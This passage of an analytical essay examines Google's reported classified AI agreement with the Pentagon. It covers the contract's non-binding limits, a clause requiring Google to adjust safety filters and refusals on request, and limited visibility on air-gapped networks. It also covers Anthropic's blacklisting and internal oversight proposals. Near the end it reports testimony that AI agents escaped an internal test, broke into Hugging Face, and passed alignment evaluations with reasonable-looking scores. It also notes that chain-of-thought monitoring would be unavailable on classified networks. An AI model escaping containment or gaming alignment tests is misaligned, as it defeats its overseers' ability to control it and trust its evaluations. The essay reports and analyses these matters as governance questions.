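Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the classified agreement, so outsiders can compare Kirsch's claims about veto and visibility only with press reports. The Information was the first to publish the main terms, in late April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source inside Google for the limits on use. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the phrase "any lawful government purpose" to a single anonymous source.

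That phrase has gained some support since. A source confirmed to Axios that the deal was for "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). GigaLaw's short press summary, *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, attributes nearly the same words to "people with knowledge of the deal", though the same people may have spoken to several outlets. Google has confirmed the contract's existence but has not commented on its details, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

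The other terms depend more on The Information's reporting. It quoted whole sentences, which suggests that its source had the text, but the published excerpts contain no definitions and no clauses on audits or termination. Because Google amended an existing contract, older clauses that nobody has reported may still apply. Kirsch's October remark about a veto doesn't independently confirm the reported wording, because he may have been repeating press reports.

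### The reported terms

| Reported term | Whom it appears to bind | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Use for "any lawful government purpose" | The Pentagon, but only to laws that already bind it | Courts and Congress; perhaps Google, if it learned of an unlawful use |
| A statement that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, absent "appropriate human oversight and control" | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
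| No right for Google to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Google | The Pentagon |
| Google helps adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | Google | The Pentagon |

"Any lawful government purpose" mostly describes how far Google's permission extends. An unlawful use would presumably fall outside it, but Google would have to find out about the use and then show that it was unlawful. Government lawyers judge legality first, and on a classified operation they may be the only ones who do. Turner's example in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is the US campaign of strikes on boats off Venezuela. Independent legal experts pointed to possible war crimes, including second strikes on shipwrecked survivors, while the Pentagon insisted that it had acted legally. Turner put the death toll at 215 by late June.

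Some of the surveillance that worries critics is legal. Government agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles. Legal experts told Nolan that current law permits this, even though it is in practice mass surveillance. A contract limited only by lawfulness would permit it too, so any protection has to come from the sentence about surveillance and weapons.

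Google's ordinary contracts seem to further support Bullock's view that "should not" in that sentence creates no enforceable duty. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the customer "will not, and will not allow End Users to" use generative AI for clinical purposes or in services aimed at children. Google's lawyers evidently know how to write a binding restriction, and either did not seek one from the Pentagon or did not get it.

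Replacing "should not" with "will not" would still leave the restrictions unclear. The published excerpts do not define "appropriate" oversight. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes after both uses, so it may qualify both. On that reading, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it. EconoTimes summarised the BBC's account in roughly this way, with human oversight required for both uses. On the narrower reading, the phrase qualifies only the second use, and domestic mass surveillance should not happen even with oversight. Neither reading covers surveillance of people abroad.

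The weapons wording explicitly includes target selection, which is probably its most useful part. A Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. An officer could much more easily use one today to propose targets, then approve or reject them. If the officer approved nearly all of them after a few seconds' thought, Google might not call that appropriate control, but the reported terms would give it no power to decide whether it was.

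The sentence on operational decisions supports Kirsch's claim about a veto, but it covers only lawful decisions, so it doesn't require Google to accept an unlawful one. As reported, the agreement does not give Google a veto, but that wording alone would not cancel rights Google may have elsewhere. Kirsch was probably right that Google cannot block a particular operation, though it might still be able to end the contract early or let it lapse, as it did with Project Maven.

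The clearest duty in the reported text is in the clause on safety settings, under which the Pentagon can reportedly require Google's help. Bullock told Nolan that if a technical safeguard stopped the government from doing something it wanted to do, Google would have to remove it, provided the use was lawful. Google's other air-gapped customers can also have filters changed, but under the Google Cloud terms they can do so only where the service permits it, and they take sole responsibility for the output.

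It is unclear how far that duty goes. Some filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and an engineer can switch them off quickly. Models also learn during training to refuse some requests, and removing that behaviour may take more training. The phrase "safety settings and filters" could mean only the separate programs, or could also cover a version of Gemini that refuses less.

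### Why critics say there are no restrictions

Turner writes that Google handed over its AI "without restrictions against killer robots or mass AI spying", and a few pages later quotes the sentence that names both. He means binding restrictions, so the two passages are consistent. His April post on X, which Nolan quotes, was more precise, describing the deal as having "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

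His reading is stronger when the clauses are taken together. A limit with no legal force could still have some effect if Gemini refused to help with mass surveillance, or if Google could step in when it heard of a violation. But the Pentagon can reportedly ask Google to change what Gemini refuses to do, and Google has no veto over operations that the Pentagon considers lawful. Embarrassment is then almost the only way the sentence on surveillance and weapons could restrain the Pentagon, and it is unlikely on a classified network.

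The shorter versions of this criticism are misleading. The OECD database's machine-written summary describes a contract "without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance" but doesn't explain that the text mentions both, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the negotiators had ignored the subject. Turner also overstates his case when he writes that the deal has no binding provisions on ethics at all, since he had only press excerpts and couldn't rule out an unleaked clause. The evidence supports the narrower claim that no enforceable restriction beyond lawfulness has come to light.

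### What Google sees when someone uses Gemini

Kirsch's claim about visibility depends more on where the software runs than on what the contract permits. Suppose an analyst gives Gemini several thousand messages and asks it which of the senders oppose the government. On Google's ordinary commercial cloud, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst's software sends the messages over the internet to a Google data centre, where Gemini processes them.
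2. Google keeps a temporary copy of the input for up to 24 hours by default, to speed up later requests, according to Google Cloud's *Data governance*.
3. If Google's monitoring flags the prompt as possible abuse, Google can store it for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read it and ask the customer to explain, as Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes.
4. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe, Google can suspend or end the customer's access.

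Google can therefore log the request, filter it and cut the customer off. It doesn't always use these powers, especially with large customers. Any customer may ask to opt out of logging. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* limited logging to customers who had accepted the standard online terms and did not pay by invoice, which would have excluded many big organisations. For at least one newer Gemini model, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from human review by default. An organisation the size of the Pentagon might well avoid routine review even on the commercial service. But its requests would still pass through Google's machines, and Google could start reviewing them or close the account.

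On an air-gapped system, the same request never reaches Google's wider network. Google's product for this is called Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. The hardware arrives in racks, and someone downloads the software elsewhere and carries it in on a portable drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. The system needs no link to Google and can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", according to the datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. After installation, the analyst's request would go like this:

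1. The analyst's software sends the messages to a server inside the isolated network, where a local copy of Gemini processes them.
2. Any safety filters run on the local machines as well, with whatever settings the customer has asked for.
3. Local software keeps audit logs. The operators choose how long to keep them and can feed them into a separate security-monitoring system.
4. Administrators on the isolated network decide who may use the service and can withdraw a user's access.

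Whether Google sees anything depends on who operates and administers the system. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* divides this work between infrastructure operators, who maintain the system and monitor security alerts and logs, and platform administrators, who manage users and can also view logs. It doesn't assign either role to Google or the customer.

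Google's other pages differ on who operates its AI systems. One describes a product that customers "host, control, and manage" on their premises. But the Google Cloud terms offer foundation models through its main AI programming interface only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", and customers may not download the models. In *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025), a Google vice president describes the isolated platform as "physically located and managed by Google", in Google's data centres or at forward military sites.

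An "air-gapped" system can still have Google employees present. A few employees with security clearances might maintain the servers and see some of the logs, but those logs might show only when an account used Gemini, not what the user asked. These employees also couldn't share classified details with colleagues who lack clearances, including nearly everyone who might review or question the contract. Kirsch's phrase "limited visibility" fits this arrangement better than a claim that Google sees nothing.

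Cutting off access is also harder. Google can't remotely close an account on a network it isn't connected to, so it would have to rely on any staff it had on site or on the customer obeying an instruction to stop. It could also withhold new versions of the software, but that would take longer to have an effect. The Google Cloud terms let Google suspend AI services immediately for certain violations, such as using Gemini's output to build a competing product or aiming a service at children. They also incorporate Google's general policy on prohibited uses, but they don't list a breach of that policy among the grounds for immediate suspension, though the main customer agreement may.

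An air gap also makes it harder to notice when the model misbehaves. Turner argues that Google's case for the safety of an advanced model would rely heavily on people monitoring its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Google's specialists could not do this on a classified network, and by default the military would not have trained people to do it instead, though the Pentagon could prove that prediction wrong by training its own monitors. The concern applies even to someone who fully trusts the Pentagon to obey the law, and it is the closest link between the visibility problem and Kirsch's worry about superintelligence.

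### Whether the Pentagon uses this system

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has said that the classified agreement uses Google Distributed Cloud, but it is the obvious candidate. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for top-secret defence work, and the Impact Level 6 approval followed in May 2025. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and audit logging among the services approved at that level. Google last reviewed the list on 20 April 2026, a week before it signed the deal.

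Gemini would more likely run on the full racks than on the portable air-gapped appliance that Google also sells, in a rugged case, for use in the field. Palmer lists only speech recognition, translation and text recognition among the appliance's ready-made models.

Google's management reassured employees that it was providing "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. An API is an interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Turner thought the phrase misleading because most people would picture requests going to Google, which could check them. He guessed that Google instead places servers inside an isolated military cluster. His guess is consistent with Google's product pages, which offer API access on machines cut off from the rest of Google. "On Google infrastructure" could also be accurate if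 Google owns or runs those machines. Management's statement therefore doesn't refute Kirsch, because it describes how the Pentagon reaches the model, not who can see the requests.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI accepted all lawful uses about two months before Google, but its terms look stricter. OpenAI says it kept control of its safety mechanisms, according to Axios, while Google agreed to adjust its own on request. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

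The difference over filters matters most on an isolated network, where the company can't see requests and so can't object to individual ones. A refusal built into the model still works there. It is a crude control, since users may find ways around it and it may block legitimate work, but it is one of the few a supplier can keep after handing over the system. Google reportedly agreed to change its built-in refusals whenever the government asks.

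The evidence about the two contracts is uneven because OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, whereas Google's terms leaked. Bullock warned that other clauses in OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. Turner acknowledges that some analysts found wide loopholes even in the published language. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Built In described the various companies' deals as similarly worded. Google's terms were probably weaker, but OpenAI's don't prove that the Pentagon would have accepted firm limits from any company.

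### Anthropic's refusal and what followed

Anthropic had stronger terms than either company and tried to keep them. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual rules for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The chronology below comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

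In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's model Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days. Hegseth had at first said that military contractors must stop using Claude altogether, according to Turner, but later limited the demand to their Pentagon work.

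Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, and the courts ruled differently. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covered.

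On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

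When Google signed in April, it had already seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for insisting on binding limits, and no court had given a final ruling on whether that was legal. This partly explains why Google's terms are so weak, and it makes them reflect a little less badly on Google's governance. It doesn't show that Google had to sign, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over an existing contract. Google could have declined to extend its work to classified networks, though it too had existing Pentagon business to lose.

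Anthropic's experience suggests that even a supplier with much stronger contract terms than Google's can't always find out how the military used its model. Turner writes that Amodei still does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. If that is right, almost any classified deployment may limit what the supplier can see. In that case, Kirsch's complaint is really about Google agreeing to supply a model for one.

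### The case for leaving lawful decisions to the government

The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress funds the armed forces and can question their leaders, and officers answer to courts and a chain of command. An AI company's executives don't answer to any of them for military decisions. If Google could veto an operation, a few unelected executives would share control of American forces.

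The argument is also practical. A commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during an operation, and a model that suddenly refused a lawful request could put soldiers at risk. Giving Google enough information to judge each use would also spread military secrets to more people. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, written for a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) interpreted the September ruling as affirming that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

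This argument is persuasive against a veto over individual operations, but much less so against limits agreed in advance, because a commander would know those limits before an operation began and could plan accordingly. The Pentagon could also buy from another company if it found the limits too strict. Compliance could be checked without showing Google every request. Turner's proposed contract terms would have used a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides, although he conceded that the Pentagon would have refused them.

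The argument also relies on the law to prevent the worst uses, but the law has gaps. An agency that buys Americans' data and profiles them with AI may be acting lawfully only because Congress wrote the surveillance statutes before such systems existed. Congress could close the gap for every supplier, which would be better than leaving each company to negotiate its own rules. But when Google signed its agreement in April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI.

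## How Google reviews military work and who can stop it

Google says it checks work against its AI Principles and acceptable use policies before signing a contract with a public body. At an internal meeting after the classified agreement, Google DeepMind's leaders told staff that a "robust process" kept Pentagon contracts in line with the principles. They added that Google was pursuing more contracts in areas like cybersecurity and biosecurity. Kirsch complained that Google's oversight was not meaningful. For oversight to be meaningful, a review must be able to lead Google to refuse the work.

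### What the reviewers weigh

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* reproduces an interview from after the 2025 rewrite of the principles, in which Hassabis said that Google has to weigh a proposal's benefits thoughtfully and that they must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". He called this a high bar and said "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. A promise to decide when the time comes doesn't bind anyone in this way, because no decision would break it.

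Hassabis was partly right about the history. Google was already weighing benefits against harms in 2018, but it also had a list of forbidden uses that applied whatever the benefits. He co-wrote the post that announced the list's removal, which left only the weighing of benefits against harms, a matter of judgement.

That judgement has sometimes gone against military work. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting a proposal that was among the successful entries. Records that Bloomberg saw show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". This is the best public evidence against Kirsch, because it suggests that a review can stop a military project that Google had a good chance of winning. It also shows how little outsiders learn about these decisions, since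 the official explanation didn't mention ethics.

The reviewers of the drone project could see what the technology was for. The classified agreement covers any lawful government purpose, so nobody at Google could have listed its uses in April, let alone weighed the benefits of each against the harms. Turner makes this objection in his essay, and Google's description of its process doesn't address it. The process might work well for a cybersecurity contract with a defined task, but with an open-ended contract, reviewers can judge only the customer and the wording.

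### Who decides

Pichai appears to have the last word. Turner writes that Pichai signed the deal, and the employees who wanted Google to refuse classified work addressed their letter to him. Google Cloud sells the service and Google DeepMind builds the models, but there is no public evidence that the lab's leaders could veto a sale. Pichai answers to the board of Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said in a 2025 interview that he knew Brin didn't like military use of AI. If Hinton was right, Brin's dislike did not keep Google out of classified work.

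Google has not described any role for outsiders in these reviews. In his July thread, Kirsch recalled that an independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. By his account, the board met once, informally, in 2015 and then effectively ceased to exist.

Members of Congress can question AI companies about their Pentagon agreements, but a single senator can't compel them to answer. In July 2026 Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked AI companies for more information about the terms because she was concerned that the agreements would permit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons with little or no human oversight. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell what anyone could enforce. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside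 the main federal purchasing rules. The parties to such an agreement negotiate their own safeguards and dispute process.

### Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has given the fullest inside account of what happened when an employee tried to stop the deal. His objections began in January 2026 over a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. After federal agents killed two people, he learned that Google sold the department cloud services. Jeff Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner says none of them replied.

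He turned his attention to the Pentagon in late February, when it gave Anthropic its ultimatum. He wrote the petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a few friends helped him collect signatures. Turner counts more than 250 signatures, while early press coverage reported more than 100. In March, Dean signed a legal brief in which AI professionals from rival companies supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. The employees had some effect on the Pentagon, at least for a few weeks. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the brief had made some officials more worried that Google might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018.

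On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and suggested that Dean head a new body to review military contracts. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate his 25-page proposal. Turner sent it to them and got no answer. When he followed up, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. He warned the senior staff that the Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until early July to accept "any lawful use" terms. They did not reply, and Google signed on 27 April. Turner left on 9 June, according to his *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

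Turner left the policy staff's names out of his essay but gave them to the New York City Council, which subpoenaed him for a hearing on AI regulation on 5 October. He named Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who "never finished evaluating" the proposal, Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Turner's earlier accounts differed slightly. In the essay he wrote that Hassabis's lieutenants never evaluated the proposal, while in the shorter article he mentioned an initial review by relatively junior staff. The October version is the fairest to Dafoe and Larter because it allows that a review had started.

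Outsiders can check the public steps. The New York Times reported on the petition, Dean's signature on the brief is public, and Turner has published a version of the proposal. But readers have only Turner's word for the unanswered emails, Hassabis's instruction, the silence of the policy staff, and the praise from a leading legal expert he doesn't name. He quotes no private messages without permission, and tells readers that they can't verify his characterisations and should weight them accordingly. Testimony under subpoena would carry more weight than a personal essay, but it would still be Turner's own account.

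Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would expect such a threat to have won at least some binding limits in the contract. The evidence can't support that conclusion, since Dean might have made the threat and found that Pichai was willing to lose him.

The silence may also have an innocent explanation. The policy staff had less than four weeks to assess a long legal document from a researcher outside their team, and Turner allows for "some unknown but legitimate complication". Even so, Google evidently had no procedure that guaranteed him a decision before it signed. The lack of a procedure helps Kirsch's case more than proof of bad faith would, because replacing people who acted in bad faith would not by itself create one.

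### The proposed review body

Turner rewrote his proposal to suit any AI company and published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The first of its two standards bars a company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person independently judges each attack. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to assess them would fail this test, even if an officer approved every one. The second forbids using AI to profile people from bulk data unless investigators already have specific reasons to suspect them as individuals. It covers data the government buys as well as data it collects.

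A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would check contracts against these standards. Four members would come from the company's AI research division, two would come from the division that sells to governments, and one would be an independent expert. Most contracts would go ahead at once, but those that might involve targeting or profiling would wait ten business days, which could be extended once by ten days.

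The body could not block anything. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times the chief executive overrode the body's findings. Leaders who wanted to change the body's powers would have to give those staff 30 days' notice and disclose any findings still outstanding.

This is much less than the independent oversight Kirsch wanted. Nearly all the members would be Google employees, and the public would see none of their reports. Google could have set up the body and still signed the same contract, though signing would have caused it some embarrassment in front of its own staff.

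The conditions on deployment were much more demanding. For targeting or profiling, the AI would have to run on the company's own cloud, where the company could monitor it and suspend access. The customer could use an air-gapped system only for other work, with models from which the company had removed the relevant abilities. A classified network can't easily meet those terms, so Google had a commercial reason to reject the proposal as a whole. But Google could have accepted the review body and rejected the rest, since Turner had deliberately included provisions he was willing to bargain away.

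Turner acknowledged that the proposal also had a weakness, because it depended on the chief scientist being reasonable long enough to appoint the members. In Turner's plan, the chief scientist was Dean, who left Google in August.

### Hassabis's seat at the table

Hassabis had once wanted structures of this kind. After the sale to Google, he tried to make DeepMind more separate from Google, under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. He then worked on building trust with Google's leaders. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of him that Turner quotes at length, he describes this as growing up and moving "from idealist to realist".

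He gives two reasons for the change. He expects a board would fail to "do the right thing" under real pressure, and that a written charter would probably set the wrong limits because nobody can foresee the important cases years in advance.

Hassabis's doubts about boards are reasonable. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after staff and investors revolted. Turner answers that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board member and has worse incentives, since he owns shares in the company, works with friends and has tied his self-image to its success.

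The other difference is secrecy. When OpenAI's board failed, the public knew it had objected, but Hassabis's part in the classified agreement is still private.

Hassabis may well have supported the deal. In the interview he said that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. Turner replies that Google could have supplied the Pentagon for some uses and refused others. But if Hassabis thought the terms were acceptable, the deal doesn't show that he lacked influence, and the employees who had relied on him to refuse had misjudged what he wanted.

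### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. The same day's announcement said Dean was leaving Google after 27 years to co-found an independent company for research in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai and Hassabis explained the changes to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture as artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) came close.

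A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's exit were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. This doesn't rule out that the Pentagon influenced either man's decision, but there is no good evidence that it did. Turner credits Dean with honouring a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but concedes that no public information ties his departure to the deal. Google is also a founding investor in Dean's new company, which would be unusual if he had resigned in protest. Axios cited delayed models and the loss of several top researchers as background to the shake-up, though Google did not attribute the changes to delays.

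The reshuffle matters to Kirsch's argument whatever caused it. In the spring, worried employees had taken their case to Dean and Hassabis. By the time Kirsch resigned in October, Dean had left and Hassabis was an adviser to the person running the lab. The trust that staff had placed in Hassabis did not carry over to his successor, Kavukcuoglu, as a binding rule would have. Some employees also thought that the lab had lost influence within Google because its head was now a senior vice president rather than a chief executive.

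### Oversight of more powerful systems

Kirsch's claim about superintelligence needs different evidence, because the rules for military contracts don't govern how Google trains its models. Google's main policy for that is its Frontier Safety Framework, under which it tests models for "critical capability levels", the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.1 also discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought. In a filing with the OECD, Google said that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to one of these levels, which leaves the choice to Google.

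Google has also made promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes as voluntary. The next year, the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over these commitments. Google published a six-page summary of its safety testing three weeks after releasing a preview of the model, and did not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute or other government agencies had taken part in the tests.

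Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. A minister who was asked in Parliament to assess Google's compliance said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The minister announced no investigation or penalty.

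The position in the United States is only slightly firmer. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 President Trump signed an agreement with AI companies that sets out voluntary steps and largely lets them police themselves. California is a partial exception, because a law it passed in 2025 lets the state's attorney general seek fines from large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. This gives an official outside Google real power over the company, although Google still writes the framework.

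The tests may miss dangerous behaviour, so better enforcement would not solve the whole problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York council about AI agents that escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they followed their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI took days to find out. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also testified, and that none could put a number on the worst-case risk.

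Hassabis seems to accept part of Kirsch's point. His proposed standards body would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and critics pointed out that this might not cover models used only inside a company. At the hearing, Turner criticised the plan for an industry-funded body. Kirsch's prediction that Google's governance will be inadequate for superintelligence cannot be verified yet, but Google has not shown that anyone outside the company could reliably make it stop.

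### Anthropic's trustees

Kirsch had recommended Anthropic for its governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. The table compares the trust with Google's review process and Turner's proposal.

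| | Google's contract reviews | Turner's review body | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Google has not said | Six senior staff and one independent expert | Trustees with no financial stake |
| Power over a contract | Apparently enough to end a drone project | Advice only | None directly; the trustees elect directors |
| Who learns of a disagreement | Nobody outside, unless it leaks | The company's AI staff, once a year | Nobody, unless the trustees or the company disclose it |

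Anthropic's trustees are more independent than anyone known to review contracts at Google. But they choose directors and do not approve sales, so they can influence contracts only slowly. In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms, which left little time to replace a board. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of its shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

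Sceptics doubt that legal structure explains Anthropic's refusal at all. The company risked losing the computing power it buys from Amazon and Google, and executives determined to avoid that risk could probably have bypassed the trustees.

Anthropic's governance has not reassured all of its researchers about superintelligence either. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, saying that AI companies were "gambling" with human lives. He told the New York council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of advanced AI on the current path. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore".

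## What other staff said and what their contracts let them say

Besides Kirsch and Turner, who quit over the Pentagon deal, at least three people left Google between June and October 2026 for reasons related to Kirsch's. René Mayrhofer was a director responsible for Android's security, while Sofia Liguori and Bilal Chughtai worked at Google DeepMind. Their accounts are good evidence of why they left, but nothing public suggests that any of them worked on the Pentagon contract, and they probably knew little more about its terms than anyone who followed the news.

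### Why others left

By June, Mayrhofer's decision to resign over the Pentagon contracts had become "unavoidable", according to TechRadar. He cited his pacifism and complained that Google had made decisions without internal debate. Kirsch's proposals would not have met the first objection, because a pacifist would object to military AI however well Google supervised it. The complaint about debate is closer to Kirsch's. Mayrhofer worked outside DeepMind, so frustration with how Google makes decisions wasn't confined to the AI lab. But Kirsch wanted someone independent to have the power to stop a contract, which internal debate alone would not provide.

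Liguori's objections began with Israel. She joined the lab in May 2023 and worked on using AI to cut the energy lost in running the electricity grid. While on maternity leave, she learned more about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. In August 2025 she wrote to her immediate colleagues, asking how they could do "AI for good" without even discussing Nimbus. Breese reports that a senior manager refused her request to raise it in a team meeting. Liguori also said that links she posted internally disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", under a policy against "aggressive language". The news site openDemocracy has seen her letter, but Liguori is the only source for the refusal and the deletions.

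She decided to leave because of the classified agreement. She stopped working the day after it became public, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned in October. She therefore probably saw little of the lab from inside while Kirsch was developing his argument about governance.

In the spring, about two months before Kirsch's essay, Liguori told Bloomberg while still employed that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said, according to IBTimes UK. This is useful support for Kirsch's claim that the lab relied on trust, because she said it before he did and under her own name.

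Better oversight probably wouldn't have kept her, though. She told Biddle that she could not bear to stay at a company whose AI would contribute to killing and make it "easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her resignation letter, she also objected to more than military uses, calling the race to deploy AI agents in today's society a "net evil".

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a narrower reason: Google's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of the automated "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Google could have answered that objection with stricter terms. Liguori's own words fit the broader objection better.

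Chughtai left in September over the risk of losing control of AI, not over military contracts. His concern overlaps with Kirsch's remark that Google's governance was inadequate for developing superintelligence safely. But a researcher can fear losing control of AI and still think Google is as well governed as any other lab, so Chughtai's departure doesn't by itself support Kirsch's claim.

| | Left in 2026 | Reasons given | Would independent oversight have met the objection? |
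|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch | October | Weak governance of military work and of future superintelligence | Yes, if the overseer could block decisions |
| Mayrhofer | June | Pacifism; decisions taken without internal debate | Only the complaint about debate, and only in part |
| Liguori | October | Work for the US and Israeli militaries | Probably not |
| Chughtai | September | Risk of losing control of AI | Unclear |

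Kirsch is unusual in this group because his main complaint was about oversight. Mayrhofer and Liguori agreed with him that Google had gone wrong in its dealings with the military, but they would presumably have objected even if a company with excellent governance had decided to supply the Pentagon. Counting all the resignations as support for Kirsch's view would therefore exaggerate how many people shared it.

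### The union campaign

The union drive at DeepMind's London offices has more in common with Kirsch's argument. It began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology magazine WIRED. The staff organised through the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers called United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW).

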